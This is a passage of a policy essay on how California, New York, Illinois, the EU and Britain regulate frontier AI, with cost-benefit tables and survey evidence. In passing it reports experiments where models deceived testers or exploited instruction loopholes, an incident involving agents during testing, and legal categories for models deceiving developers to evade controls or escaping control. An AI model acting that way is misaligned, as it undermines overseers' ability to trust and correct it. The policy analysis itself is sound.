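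Leaving out the two rows with a risk of 1 in 1,000 makes the same test favour the $1 billion rule, which never falls short by more than $1 billion. The method therefore shifts the disagreement from probabilities to which assumptions are plausible enough to include, and advocates can change the answer by adding or removing an extreme case. Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, which rules out any policy that fails to do good in the first row, whatever the other rows show. The $1 billion rule would fail that test unless it had other benefits, such as preventing ordinary hacking accidents.

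The table is more useful for improving a policy than for choosing one. The rule does worst when development moves abroad, so legislators could apply it to every company that sells AI in their country, wherever the company trains its models. They could also agree on a common standard with other governments before making the rule stricter. The pause loses at least $259 billion a year unless the risk is very high, so a government could plan how to enforce a pause without imposing one yet.

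## How governments have made the trade-off

Governments that have regulated frontier AI mostly made their rules cheaper and narrower until legislators could support them without agreeing on the size of the risk. The clearest case is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a demanding bill on 29 September 2024 and signed a much lighter one exactly a year later. None of these governments seems to have chosen its law by calculating how much risk each dollar of compliance would remove.

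### The bill California rejected

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the committee analysis in CalMatters' bill history, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits, set up a state Board of Frontier Models, and made companies that rent out computing power check whether customers planned to train a covered model. A developer whose model caused deaths or property damage could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

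In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by overlooking smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of any large model, without considering whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

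The message contains no estimate of the bill's cost or of the risk it addressed. Newsom pointed to work in progress, such as federal guidance on national security risks and his agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, didn't believe Newsom's argument about smaller models, because a bill that also covered them would have been more likely to be vetoed. The law Newsom signed in 2025 supports this doubt. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its rules depend no more on how people use a model than SB 1047's did, so the threshold can't have been enough to make him veto a bill. The two differ most in how much they require of developers, although the evidence of danger had also grown in the meantime.

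### What the governor's experts counted as evidence

Newsom had asked three scholars to work out a better approach: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but it argued that models, simulations and the history of other industries count as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

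Much of the evidence of danger came from the developers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Bommasani and colleagues also cite experiments in which models deceived their testers or exploited loopholes in their instructions. They describe this behaviour as harmless so far but possibly a sign of worse to come.

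To keep speculation in check, lawmakers have been advised to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. California's 2025 law adopts a version of this test by excluding the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Bommasani and colleagues make a more original argument about cost. They argue that disclosure can conflict with innovation, security and trade secrets, but only once an industry has made all the improvements that involve no trade-off. They believe AI companies are far from that point, because the companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use and only have to share it. This is convincing for a risk assessment that a company has already written, but less so for the government's work, since somebody has to read what companies send.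 Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks would cost a federal agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger.

### What survived in SB 53

Like SB 1047, SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, but it drops the ban on dangerous releases, the audits and the state board. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risks it has assessed from using its models in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This last duty partly addresses the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because it applies to models the company never releases.

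The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) fines large developers up to $1 million for each failure to follow their own frameworks, but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A company that promises more can therefore break the law in more ways, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

The bill had been stricter earlier in 2025. The committee analysis lists the changes, which include cutting the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. According to the analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The opponents included several technology trade groups, though Anthropic supported the bill. That explanation is better evidence than the amendments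 alone that industry pressure weakened the law, but it doesn't show which group asked for which change.

One of the amendments may have cost more safety than it saved in paperwork. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", and the law now recognises four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and people are hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
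- developers lose control of a model, and people are hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack physically injured no one and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the last category in SB 53's definition might apply, and the outside investigators found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could plausibly argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack. The same goes for the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. An earlier draft of the bill defined some kinds of incident more broadly, but legislators limited them to cases that cause actual harm. Incident reports are meant to warn the government before a disaster, but this definition leaves out most of the near misses that could provide that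 warning.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required safety protocols before a model's release and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, objecting in a memo that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law closely follows California's and cuts the fines by 90%.

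The final version still improves on California's law in several ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72-hour reporting deadline when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. A large developer must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The office charges these developers for its running costs, which partly answers the worry that regulators will take staff from work on present harms. However, New York copied California's four kinds of incident, so its reporting rule also leaves out near misses.

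Illinois went further in July 2026 by adding yearly independent audits of whether large developers comply, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from trusting companies' own documents to verifying them. Developers must publish redacted versions of the audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Governor JB Pritzker presenting the law as support for "responsible innovation and growth".

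| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
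| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois figures for revenue, fines and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

An earlier version of California's bill would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the bill history in CalMatters. Illinois's audits start two years earlier, in 2028. If too few auditors are ready by then, companies may get quick, superficial audits. Even a thorough audit checks whether a company follows the rules, which is of limited value if the company's own framework sets weak requirements.

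The fines in all three states are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, so it deters mainly by attracting publicity and lawsuits. In California and New York, smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. Shavell's reasoning about firms that can't pay for the harm they cause suggests that fines are needed more for smaller developers, since they have less to lose in court.

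### Europe's late addition

The European Commission published an impact assessment before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The assessment compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. It recommended binding rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else. The Commission justified this mostly by present or familiar harms, such as discrimination and unsafe products, and sought to limit costs by exempting most AI from the binding rules.

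The assessment didn't cover separate duties on general-purpose models because the proposal contained none. The Commission had classified each AI system by its intended purpose, and a model that can draft a contract or write software has no single purpose. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this gap obvious. The member governments and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations that followed, and agreed on the final version in December 2023. EU institutions have agreed to assess the impact of their own major amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Nobody fully assessed the rules for general-purpose models, so the part of the Act that most directly regulates development never had the kind of official cost comparison that the rules on hiring software had.

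The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties go beyond disclosure, because a developer that honestly published a reckless plan would still break the law. The maximum fine is far higher, at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

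The number of operations is only the default test. Bommasani and colleagues note with approval that regulators can also consider a model's measured abilities, its training data and how many people or businesses use it. A panel of scientists can warn the regulator about a dangerous model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. This flexibility reduces the chance of regulating the wrong models, but it gives officials more discretion and makes it harder for companies to know in advance which rules apply.

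### Britain puts an agreement first

Britain has considered a law on frontier AI for more than two years without introducing one. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued in a report on large language models that fears about human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It thought an existential threat was almost certain not to arise within three years and highly unlikely to within ten. But it could not rule out smaller catastrophes, and it asked the government to work out how one might happen and what the warning signs would be.

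The committee's forecast supports putting present harms first, but it is little evidence of how much attention speculative risks had taken from those harms. A ten-year horizon is also less reassuring for lawmakers than it seems, because laws take years to draft, pass and enforce. A danger that arrives in the eleventh year may need rules well before then.

The UK government announced in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, then delayed it. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in December 2026.

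Negotiating an international agreement before passing domestic law answers the objection that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. But it does nothing about accidents in the meantime, and an agreement on principles binds no company until governments write it into law. Britain could reduce this risk now by passing a few duties that are cheap to comply with, such as incident reporting, which would give developers little reason to leave. The reports could go to its existing AI Security Institute.

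### How the laws limit cost and speculation

Thresholds address the objection that regulation crushes small companies. Small developers know they are exempt, and the regulator can concentrate on a few firms. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, stress that laws with different aims need different thresholds, because an anti-discrimination law covers different systems from a law on frontier models.

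Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds by when a company can measure them, how easily, and whether outsiders can check the result. Computation does well on the first test because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. After three years it would fall below both. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend using computation only as a first filter.

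They also warn against thresholds based on company size, since a fairly small company like China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. California still added a revenue threshold in SB 53, but the legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it may then need another law.

**Disclosure before prohibition** addresses the objection that officials know too little to write good rules, but it doesn't stop developers from doing anything. Under SB 53, a developer could honestly report that its safeguards were poor and still release the model, as long as its framework allowed this. Some scholars call the pursuit of transparency without real change "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues reply that journalists, researchers and officials can use what companies publish to hold them to account. This works only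 if someone has the power to act on the information.

**Duties triggered by measured capabilities** address the complaint that the danger is hypothetical, because they apply only after tests have found a dangerous ability. SB 53 moves in this direction by requiring large developers to explain which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. But developers choose the thresholds themselves, and tests can miss some of a model's abilities.

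A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would also come too late to protect outsiders from the test meant to reveal them. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until at least part of its training is complete, and the Hugging Face attack happened during such testing. It makes more sense for computation to trigger the duty to contain tests, and for measured abilities to trigger safeguards on release.

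**Review dates** address the worry that early rules become permanent mistakes. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. New York's regulator must propose any updates it thinks necessary in yearly reports from 2028. Legislators can ignore both. California's SB 53 has no expiry date. An expiry date would put more pressure on legislators, because the law would lapse unless they renewed it, but a useful law could also lapse because they were distracted.

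### Did anyone compare the rules with action on present harms?

None of these governments appears to have compared its frontier rules with putting the same effort into reducing present harms. Newsom came closest in his veto message, when he contrasted SB 1047 with bills on known risks that he had already signed. The veto therefore freed no time or money for those bills, and he didn't estimate what either approach would achieve.

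His expert group could not have made the comparison from its own findings, because its remit was frontier models and it left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. This was a reasonable way to finish a difficult job in nine months, but it meant that the people best placed to say whether frontier rules deserved priority never had to consider the question. The House of Lords committee did discuss priorities, but it did not measure what concern about extinction had displaced.

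The omission matters less for SB 53 than it would for a costly law. The committee analysis distinguishes risks that have already had real effects, such as deepfakes and bias, from "more speculative" ones, and describes the evidence dilemma that the speculative risks create. Legislators then chose a law with light requirements that left room for other laws, and California regulated several present harms in the same year. A state that planned to hire dozens of scarce engineers for frontier oversight would have had much more reason to consider what else those engineers could do.

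### What American guidance asks of regulators

Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in 2003, sets out how US federal agencies should weigh a rule's costs against benefits that can't be measured. Agencies should put numbers on costs and benefits where they can. If an important benefit can't be measured, they should ask how small it could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost, which is the break-even analysis that Sunstein recommends. Where the science is too uncertain for probabilities, agencies may present separate scenarios. They may also consider waiting for better evidence, but they must count the cost of the delay.

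The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023 with a version that used a discount rate of 2% and gave more weight to effects on later generations. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. Preventing $1 billion of damage 30 years from now is worth $552 million today at 2%, but only $131 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters much less to someone who expects a catastrophe soon. Preventing the same damage three years from now is worth $942 million at 2% and $816 million at 7%.

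Congress and state legislatures don't have to follow the circular, so nobody had to do this analysis for the state laws. Here is a rough version for the paperwork alone. Suppose a disclosure law covers ten large developers, and each spends 3,000 hours a year on it at $300 an hour, the high end of Rinehart's estimate for an early version of New York's bill. The total is $9 million a year. At $14.2 million per life saved, the law breaks even under the following conditions.

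| Size of the accident | Value of the lives lost | Cut in yearly chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | $710 million | 1.3 in 100 |
| 1,000 deaths | $14.2 billion | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 million deaths | $14.2 trillion | 6 in 10 million |

The first row sets a high bar, because publishing safety documents seems unlikely to cut the yearly chance of a fifty-death accident by more than one percentage point. If such accidents were the only concern, even a cheap law might not be worth its cost. The case for disclosure therefore depends on preventing larger disasters or property damage, or on giving later lawmakers useful information. The calculation leaves out the cost of slower research, which could be considerable.

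Even a perfect analysis under Circular A-4 wouldn't settle the distraction argument. The circular tells agencies to compare different ways of dealing with the same problem, such as a strict rule and a lenient one. It doesn't tell them to consider whether their staff would do more good working on another problem.

To reduce the burden of regulation, Trump's January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. An agency that wrote a rule on frontier AI might therefore have to give up protections against present harms. The order exempts regulations that serve a national security function, which might include a frontier AI rule, and it doesn't apply to laws passed by Congress.

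### What the public wants AI rules to achieve

Legislators also weigh these goals by asking what voters want, and a July 2026 study offers some evidence. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, put the government or companies in charge, and operated nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

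Safety mattered most to participants, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. Who should be in charge and at what level made only about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China, the difference was too small to rule out chance. People with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, which may be relevant to how lawmakers and their advisers see the issue.

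A 12-point gap shows a clear preference for safety, but it hardly shows that people want safety regardless of the drawbacks. Participants didn't see the drawbacks of either choice, such as higher prices or a slower search for new medicines. They also rated proposals aimed at innovation above the midpoint of the scale, so many people evidently want rules that serve both goals.

The study is weaker evidence about laws on frontier AI than its title suggests, because the researchers asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. In those settings, "safety" could mean protection from unfair dismissal, wrongful arrest or a weapon that selects the wrong target. Someone who chose safety every time might want strict rules on police software and have no opinion about model training. The results show many people would accept some loss of innovation to make AI safer, but they were not asked to choose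 between preventing catastrophes and reducing the harms AI already causes.
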